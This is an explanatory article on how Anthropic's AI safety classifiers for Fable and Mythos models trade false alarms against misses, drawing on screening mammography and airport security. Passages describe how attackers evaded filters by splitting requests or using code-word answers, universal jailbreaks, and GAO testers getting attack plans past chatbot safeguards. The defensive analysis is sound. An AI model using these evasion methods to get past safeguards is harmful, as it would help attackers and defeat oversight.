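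Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin because of its stronger cybersecurity abilities, but updated the safeguards so that they raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. They still triggered more often than those on Opus 5. That month, Anthropic's help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, although the safeguards had blocked nearly every biology question at Fable 5's launch three months earlier. These rates again do not count cases where the filter blocks a virologist's work as intended. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and directs organisations in those fields to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

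### Requests, sessions and exam questions

The published figures below for how often such filters intervene range from 0.05% to nearly 100%, largely because they have different denominators.

| Share blocked or switched | Share of what | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Requests from real users | Constitutional Classifiers, as reported in 2025 |
| 0.05% | Requests from real users | Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 |
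| Under 5% | Sessions | Fable 5 at launch |
| About 8% | Tasks in a general benchmark index | Fable 5 before launch |
| 36% | 120 exam questions in eight subjects | Fable 5 |
| Nearly 100% | One testing company's biology and cybersecurity questions | Fable 5 |

The first two figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, who took the 0.38% from an earlier paper on the same family of filters. Those filters cover only weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's filters also cover cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model and some AI research. If harmful requests are as rare as they seem, nearly all flags on real traffic are false alarms.

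A rate per request can look tiny next to a rate per session and still describe an equally strict filter. If each request has an independent 0.05% chance of setting off the filter, the chance that at least one request in a session of 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 = 4.9%

A filter that flags 0.05% of requests interrupts about 0.5% of 10-request sessions and about 5% of 100-request sessions. Anthropic gave 5% of sessions as the ceiling for Fable 5. At the older rate of 0.38%, the filter would interrupt 32% of 100-request sessions. Without the session lengths, nobody can tell whether Fable 5's filters were stricter per request than the earlier ones. Real flags also cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses tends to ask another, which lowers the share of sessions affected for a given number of flags.

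With fallback, one flag can affect every later request in the conversation. If sessions had 100 requests, the filter flagged 0.05% of requests and nobody ever switched back, the weaker model would answer about 2.5% of all requests, 50 times the share flagged.

Averages over sessions also hide how much the filter's effect varies between people, from never being stopped to being stopped constantly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes what happened when testing companies ran their usual benchmarks on Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that roughly 8% of the tasks in its index triggered a fallback, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions and published two sets of scores, one counting every refusal as a wrong answer.

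The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, shows how much false positives depend on a question's subject. It used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43.

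| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one that asked which of three senses is based on chemistry. The filter seems to have blocked almost all biology, so the results probably predate the August rewrite. Fallback also did not protect every user. The probe ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each block appeared as an error message, and such an error can halt a larger automated job.

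The overall figure of 36% means little because it would have been lower with more philosophy questions and higher with more biology. The results for single subjects are more useful, but each is based on only 15 questions. Even though all 15 school biology questions were blocked, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. The probe's write-up emphasizes that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. No computer security questions were blocked, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because exam questions test knowledge and Fable 5's cybersecurity filter mainly targets requests to carry out tasks.

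### What a fall in over-refusal can mean

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which lets more misuse through, or by building a better detector, which can reduce them without missing more misuse. In 2024, differences in threshold seemed to explain most of the differences between models. OR-Bench, which tested models on a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, found a correlation of 0.89 between models' safety and their over-refusal. Models that were better at refusing harmful prompts usually also refused harmless ones more often.

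More recent results in the Fable 5.1 system card look different. The card reports how often several models handled harmful prompts safely and how often they refused harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each model was tested with no system prompt and with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely, bare | With system prompt | Harmless prompts refused, bare | With system prompt |
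|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |

Across the four models with the system prompt, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal is zero. Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless prompts but was only third best on harmful ones. Within each model, the system prompt raised both safety and over-refusal. Adding it changed almost only the threshold for Opus 5, whose d′ is 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, and for Sonnet 5, whose d′ is 4.4 without and 4.6 with. Fable 5's d′ fell from 5.6 to 5.1, but the first value rests on a false-alarm rate of only 0.01%. Four models from one developer can't overturn a correlation across the whole field, but they do show that the trade-off still holds when a developer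 adjusts a given model and need not hold between models.

These tests measured only the models' own refusals, because Anthropic ran them without the separate classifiers it uses in production. They are therefore a poor guide to what users of Fable 5 experienced. The model alone refused about 1 in 10,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, but its classifier was also blocking harmless questions, such as ones about giraffes.

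Constitutional Classifiers are a clearer example of a better detector. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic. The exchange classifier refused only 0.038% and had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. The final production system is harder to judge. It refused 0.050%, up from 0.036% for the version before it, and testers found weaknesses about 40% less often. A stricter threshold alone might explain that, and the lower rate of weaknesses is based on a single one found in 198,000 attempts. Unless the traffic had changed, the new design explains little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, since the older design had already reached 0.073%.

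Anthropic says the August change to Fable 5's biology filter made the detector better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It reports an 85% fall in fallbacks but no miss rate, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Suppose that the launch filter flagged 90% of harmless biology requests and missed 1 harmful request in 10,000, and that the new one flags 13.5% of harmless requests, which is 85% fewer. If Anthropic had only moved the threshold, the miss rate would have risen to about 9%. To keep it at 1 in 10,000, d′, which measures how well the detector separates harmful from harmless requests, would have had to double from 2.4 to 4.8. The published figure fits either extreme, but the truth is probably somewhere in between, because retraining on detailed exceptions should improve the detector.

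A developer can also reduce blocks by deciding to allow some requests that the filter used to target. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, which attackers do more often because they usually lack the source code. Blocks on vulnerability research fell partly because of this policy change, and that part of the drop doesn't measure the filter's quality.

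The evidence that Fable 5.1's filter improved is better for ordinary defensive coding, which Anthropic had never meant to block. The company took cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. The two models were about equally hard for an automated attacker to break when it was allowed 400 calls to the model in each session. A better detector should produce this combination of fewer false alarms and similar resistance to attack. Fable 5.1's classifiers also got a perfect score on Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples, but that doesn't show how often they would make mistakes on harder cases.

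### Whether the filter was too strict

Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch because missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone making biological weapons abilities they could not find elsewhere, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Harmful and useful work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this by presenting a weapons project as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

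People whom the filter stopped can argue that a false alarm does more than annoy them. In security, it can leave a vulnerability open that a defender would have fixed. Anthropic endorses the long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers do from finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities, and the Amazon case suggests that some of what the filter blocked was available from weaker models. False alarms also slow biologists' research on medicines, in the field where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good. These losses belong in C_F, but they are hard to measure, and they fall on so small a group that they barely affect an average over all sessions.

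Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that these critics should compare Fable 5 with Opus rather than with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, because Mythos 5 was never going to be open to the public. For a user who objects to getting Opus 5% of the time, the alternative was getting it 100% of the time, and Opus was still available on the same terms as before. Mowshowitz found the filters overeager and annoying, and wants Anthropic to reduce the 5% rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

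This is a good answer to the criticism that the launch left the public worse off, but it is a weaker defence of the threshold Anthropic chose, because Anthropic could also have released the model later with a more precise filter. A few weeks of work removed most of the biology fallbacks in August. Whether waiting would have been better depends on how much everyone else gained from having Fable 5 in the meantime, which neither side has tried to estimate.

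The reply also holds only if users know when they have been switched. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the question, go to another company's model or accept the answer from Opus. Under the original plan for requests about building language models, the same researcher would have received a worse answer from Fable 5 without any notice, and might have relied on it. Virologists can see the switch, but they get answers from Opus whichever model they choose. Choosing Fable can even cost them slightly more, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter stops before any output.

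## Screening in stages and by group of user

At a security checkpoint or a breast-screening clinic, a flag leads only to a second check, such as a bag search or more images, so a false alarm does little harm and the screener can use a loose threshold. The second check is slower and more expensive, but few cases need it, and it provides new evidence.

Screening in stages works well in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women in the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working without AI recalled 2.0% of the women they screened and found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened. About one in four of the recalled women therefore had cancer, compared with one in 200 of all the women screened.

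Many screening programmes also have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, with a consensus meeting if necessary, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. A bag search weeds out false alarms, whereas double reading mainly catches cancers that one reader missed. The arithmetic differs too. Let H, M and F be the hit, miss and false-alarm rates of two judges whose errors are independent. If both must flag an item,

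hit rate = H₁ × H₂ and false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

If a flag from either is enough,

miss rate = M₁ × M₂ and false-alarm rate = F₁ + F₂ − F₁ × F₂

Pairs of real readers find far fewer cancers than the second formula predicts. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of about 258,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader had a hit rate of 63.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Two such readers with independent errors would find 87% of the cancers and raise false alarms for about 4% of healthy women. Double reading with arbitration found 73.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Arbitration removes false alarms but probably also dismisses some cancers, and the two readers miss many of the same cancers. Double reading is still an improvement, because it raises d′ from 2.4 to 2.7.

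### Two stages when harm is rare

Staged AI filters usually work like the bag search. A classifier that takes little compute checks every request, and a more careful one checks only the requests that the first one flags. In the earlier example, a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Here, the first stage has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the second has rates of 96% and 1%.

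| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the cheap stage | 99 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Flagged by both stages | 95 | 5,000 | 1 in 54 |

Together, the two stages have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the same as the single filter in the earlier example, but the second stage processes only a twentieth of the traffic. The first stage needs a very high hit rate because the second stage never checks the requests it clears. If the first stage caught only 90% of harmful requests, the system would miss about 9 more a day, however good the second stage was.

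About 2% of the final flags that a person reviews are harmful. In the laboratory, volunteers screening luggage missed about 40% of threats at that prevalence, twice the share they missed when half the bags held one. If reviewers did the same, they would recognise only 57 of the original 100 harmful requests. The filter would already have blocked the 38 that reviewers missed, but the accounts that sent them would stay open.

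Another automatic check could help the reviewers. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would cut their pile from about 5,100 requests to 340, of which one in four would be harmful. At two minutes each, reviewing would take 11 hours a day instead of 170. The price is about 5 more harmful requests that no reviewer sees. (Planting known harmful requests among the flags also raises the share of targets.)

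### When stages share blind spots

Multiplying the stages' false-alarm rates gives too low a figure if the stages make the same mistakes. If a small language model wrongly flags a question about vaccines, a larger one trained on similar data may well flag it too. The second stage's false-alarm rate of 1% applies to ordinary traffic, and the rate could be much higher for harmless requests that the first stage has flagged.

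| Careful stage's false-alarm rate on harmless requests that reach it | False alarms a day | Share of final flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 5,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 1 in 527 |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 100,000 | 1 in 1,053 |

In the last row, the cheap stage saves computing but removes none of the careful stage's false alarms.

Overlap between the two stages' misses does no harm in this arrangement. The hit rate rises slightly, from 95% to 96%, if the first stage misses only requests that the second would have missed anyway. Overlap matters much more when one layer is supposed to catch what another lets through, as when a filter guards a model that also refuses harmful requests. Suppose the model would answer 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get through both, but this rises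 to 5% if the model answers everything the filter misses. Attackers push the rate towards 5% because they look for a disguise that fools both.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ step by step

Cunningham and colleagues describe four versions of Anthropic's weapons filters. The oldest version read requests and answers separately. Attackers evaded it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in language that looked innocent without the question.

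The exchange classifier detects both tricks more often, because the model tends to reassemble the scattered pieces once it starts to answer, and code words are easier to recognise beside the request that defined them. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% without disguise, and 49% and 32% under two attacks of this type. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

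Reading the whole exchange with the larger classifier used 50% more compute than the old design. The third version therefore first screened all traffic with a model about a third of the size, which escalated about 10% to the larger classifier. Compute use fell by a factor of 5.4. Most of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the larger classifier's compute by a factor of three, so staging contributed a factor of about 1.8. The small model accounted for 77% of the new total because it read all the traffic.

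The fourth version replaced the small model with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

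The fourth version works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange token by token while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. It uses a running average, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.
2. If the average passes a loose threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%.
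4. If the combined score is high enough, the system flags the exchange for refusal. This happened to 0.05% of traffic.

The probe has to judge unfinished exchanges, but its training labels only mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so the training method gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score even if the exchange later becomes harmful. The method also heavily penalises a confident false alarm, since a single one would cut off the rest of an answer.

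Anthropic measured the flag rates in December 2025 by running the system on live traffic without letting it block anyone. About 1 in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. These are measured rates, so they already include any overlap between the stages' false alarms.

| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
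| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. The figures in the last column are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and they can't show what better attackers would find. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that worked against the third version on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

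The probe also helps catch attacks that the classifiers tend to miss together. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, its scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them learned from similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. These results slightly overstate how well every combination works, because the researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they tested, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to let it escalate requests but not refuse them.

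### Sorting mammograms by risk

In the Swedish trial, which enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, the AI scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for the riskier images, marks on suspicious areas.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload, which implies that about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group got a second reader. The table combines the paper's detection rates with the results from Gommers and colleagues.

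| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

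The higher hit rate probably overstates the benefit. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same number of cancers, so finding 1.4 more per 1,000 at screening should leave about that many fewer to appear later. The actual drop was 0.21 per 1,000, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an upper limit of 0.70. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may also have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced after the two years, or never. The hit rate with AI is about 77% if we count only cancers that would have surfaced by then without AI.

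Sorting images by risk also creates one group with more cancers and another with far fewer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its top score to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to about 9% of the women without cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 had such a cancer, about 1 in 20 of those with the top score would have it, and about 1 in 2,500 of the rest. Radiologists reading the low-risk group alone would rarely see a cancer, and people are most likely to miss what they rarely see. The Swedish figures for interval cancers suggest that this did no serious harm, perhaps because the low-risk group had so few cancers.

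The Norwegian AI gave its top score to only 40% of interval cancers. Some of the rest weren't visible at screening, but others may be of kinds that both the AI and radiologists tend to miss.

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, whereas Anthropic's probe clears 94.5% of traffic without further review. The trial is therefore good evidence for letting AI decide where people should look more closely, but weaker evidence for letting a low-compute stage dismiss items alone. Another trial in the same review comes closer to testing dismissal without human review. In that trial, AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as standard double reading, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%.

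### Sending doubtful judgments to people

AI filters handle far too many requests for people to read each one, so developers have to choose which ones to send to human reviewers. Hu's *Safety-Flag* tested sending the judgments that a model is least confident about. Six general-purpose models and four dedicated filters judged about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety test sets. The general-purpose models had an average error rate of 26%. When the least confident half of their judgments was set aside for human review, the error rate on the remaining half fell to 15%. Setting aside a random half would have left it at 26%. The study did not measure how accurate the human reviewers would be.

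This doesn't carry over easily to rare harm. Half of the traffic on the example service is 5 million requests a day, at most 100 of them harmful. A developer could afford human review for only the very small fraction of requests that score closest to the filter's threshold.

Confident misses are a more serious problem. The general-purpose models reported an average confidence of 94% but were right 74% of the time. One of them missed 54% of the harmful items. When a disguise works, the filter rates the request as harmless with high confidence, so the request never reaches a person. Hu found that rescaling the models' confidence brought it much closer to their real accuracy. But rescaling doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, so the same ones would go to reviewers.

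### Looser filters for verified users

The best threshold depends on the prevalence of malicious requests, which varies between groups of users. Someone who asks for help breaking into a computer system is less likely to be a criminal if they work for a security firm. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such requests from anonymous users is malicious, compared with 1 in 100,000 from verified professionals, and that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. With a d′ of 4, the best threshold for anonymous users blocks 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of malicious ones. The best threshold for professionals blocks 0.08% of harmless requests and misses 20% of malicious ones. In a million requests from each group, the filter would miss 23 malicious requests from anonymous users and 2 from professionals.

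Verification lowers the odds that a user is malicious by a factor that depends on who can pass it:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of malicious users who pass / share of honest users who pass)

If 1% of malicious users and 50% of honest users can pass verification, the odds that a user is malicious are 50 times lower among those who pass than among all users. If 25% of malicious users learn to pass, the odds are only halved. Verification is most useful for work such as penetration testing, where a signed contract can distinguish an honest user from a criminal but the text of the request can't.

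Airports apply the same principle in trusted-traveller lanes, where passengers who apply in advance, give their fingerprints and pass a background check go through lighter screening. These passengers still may not carry a knife. A verified user of an AI model is more like a police officer who is allowed to fly armed, because the user gets permission to do things that remain blocked for everyone else. Mistakenly approving such a user therefore does more damage than mistakenly approving a trusted traveller.

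Anthropic has made such exceptions since at least 2025, when it was vetting some users by hand and exempting them from its weapons classifiers. In October 2026 it opened a larger programme for security professionals, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set three levels of access.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
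|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some things stay forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. In August 2026, Anthropic promised a route for professional researchers in biology, and it has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program. Vetted users of either programme can get Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

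OpenAI has similar programmes but has also built separate models for some approved users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April OpenAI added further levels and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to be more permissive about security work. These changes address refusals by the model itself as well as by the filter. For biology, OpenAI offers vetted organisations its ordinary models for legitimate life sciences work, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised model, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September. Before granting research institutions special access, OpenAI considers their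 biosafety and security controls and their intended work.

Verified users accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer blocks. Anthropic normally keeps their data (for 30 days by default for Mythos) and has people review what its automated systems flag. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that most customers of Amazon's Bedrock platform could not join because Bedrock didn't yet support that review.

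### Impersonation, insiders and unequal access

A looser filter gives attackers a reason to pose as someone who qualifies for it. Anthropic may ask individuals for a physical identity document and a live selfie. Stealing an approved account is probably easier than faking a company, so the rules also cover logins. Red teams must use company-controlled devices and sign-in methods that resist phishing, and Anthropic is extending the sign-in rule to Defense Access on 15 December. These measures make impersonation harder but not impossible, and the limits on users reduce the number of accounts worth stealing.

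Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Research that could support a weapon isn't necessarily meant to, and checking the scientists' employment and identity would not have shown which research was.

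A trusted group can also be large enough for rare misuse to matter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If one exchange in 10 million had been malicious, there would have been about 13 malicious exchanges. This is a strong argument for loosening a filter instead of switching it off, since a loose threshold still catches the most blatant requests.

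The insider problem is more serious in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can often patch its software and restore its data after a cyberattack, and blocking defenders leaves systems open to other attackers. A single insider with a pathogen could do irreversible harm, so even a very low prior probability of misuse may not justify loosening filters much for the most dangerous biological work.

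Verification also favours established organisations. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, whatever their skill. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel access and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable signs of risk, but they can exclude honest defenders because of where they work. Those defenders can still use the general models, but only a more precise filter would help them there.

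## Estimating how many harmful inputs a filter misses

A filter's misses are much harder to count than its wrongful blocks. People notice when they are wrongly blocked, and many complain. A developer can also read a sample of the flagged requests and count the harmless ones. But a user who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, and the request is buried among millions of harmless ones that nobody reads. Without an estimate of the misses, the developer can't calculate the filter's hit rate, which is the share of harmful requests it catches.

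### How each field learns of its misses

Radiologists learn about many of the cancers they miss because the tumours keep growing, which is how the Swedish trial could measure hit rates. This takes two years, and some of the cancers found later were not visible at screening.

Auditors test airport security covertly rather than wait for a real attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran similar tests on chatbots in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its testers got workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the testers got round them with common techniques. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. These tests prove that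 a persistent person can get through, but they don't show what share of attempts succeed or how many real attackers are trying.

Developers also investigate misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes espionage, extortion and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it has found, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model, involved the Fable or Mythos models. This is weak evidence that their filters miss little, because Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period and a disguise that fools a filter may also fool investigators.

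Sometimes a developer can search all of its data instead of a sample. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the 133 million contractor exchanges without biological weapons classifiers. Constantin reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Those 62 amount to about one transcript for every two million exchanges. A complete search has no sampling error, but if Sonnet caught only half of the harmful transcripts, the true number is twice as high.

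The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, which helps explain why the gap lasted so long. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other, similar gaps. Testing the filter would not reveal them, because the requests that pass through these gaps never reach it.

### Why a random sample says so little

The obvious way to look for misses is to read a random sample of the requests that the filter let through. Suppose a developer reads n of them and finds nothing harmful. If a share q of all unflagged requests is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

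(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of unflagged requests contains no harmful ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the harmful share, at 95% confidence, of about 3 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 30,000, that limit is 1 in 10,000. A service with 10 million requests a day could therefore miss up to about 1,000 harmful requests daily. If its filter caught 95 a day, the share of harmful requests caught could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%.

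| Unflagged requests read, all harmless | Reading time at two minutes each | Misses a day could be as high as | Hit rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 9% |
| 300,000 | 10,000 hours | 100 | 49% |
| 3,000,000 | 100,000 hours | 10 | 90% |

Even the last row depends on some luck. If the filter missed 5 requests a day, a random sample of 3 million would contain one or two of them on average, and would contain none only about one time in five.

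### Letting a model's score guide the sample

A developer can find more harmful items with the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily where harm is likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule, so an image that 1,000 people see counts 1,000 times.

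1. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score s. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.
2. The system multiplies the item's views C by its score to get a weight, w = C × (s + ε). The tiny constant ε keeps every item in the draw. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
3. The system draws m items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy.
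4. A language model compares each item with the written policy and sets Y to 1 if the item breaks it and to 0 if not. The risk score plays no part in this decision.
5. The system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection and calculates the estimate:

θ̂ = Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p)

The last step corrects for the uneven sampling by giving an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled a tenth of the weight. For requests to a language model, C would be 1 for every request, and θ̂ would estimate the share of requests that are harmful.

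To get the margin of error, let e = (C/p)(Y − θ̂) for each sampled item, let ē be the average of e, and let X̂ be the average of C/p. Then

variance of θ̂ ≈ Σ(e − ē)² / (m(m − 1)X̂²)

and the 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

In three policy areas, the guided samples contained 6, 11 and 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size based only on views. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, guidance raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Relying more heavily on the score can widen the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items that were very unlikely to be selected had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

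Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but not what it found.

### When the score is blind to a kind of harm

The weights correct for a score that is inaccurate but still rates violating items higher on average than harmless ones. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate in their simulation, the intervals grew by 27% and then 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. Even in the worse case, violating items scored 0.5 on average and harmless ones 0.29. They did not test a kind of violation that the score rates as safe. With the simulation's ε of one millionth, an item with a score of zero would be about 200,000 times less likely to enter the sample than an average harmless item with the same number of views.

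A filter misses a harmful request when it gives the request a low score. A sample guided by that score will therefore contain harmful requests that the filter nearly caught, but few that were disguised well enough to get a very low score.

Suppose a filter lets through 1,000 harmful requests among 10 million, and the developer can check 30,000. A random sample would contain about 3 of the harmful ones, so the estimate could easily be anything from 0 to 2,000. The developer instead samples 27,000 of the 100,000 requests with the highest scores and 3,000 of the other 9.9 million. Each harmful request found counts as 3.7 in the estimate if it came from the high-scoring group and 3,300 if it came from the rest.

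If 900 of the 1,000 misses have high scores, this method works well. The developer finds about 243 of them, and the estimate is close to 900 97% of the time. But if a new disguise leaves only 100 misses with high scores, about three samples in four contain none of the other 900. The estimate is then about 100, a tenth of the true number, with a margin of error of only about 35. Most of the remaining samples contain one disguised request, which raises the estimate to about 3,400. The average over many samples is still 1,000, but hardly any single estimate is close to that.

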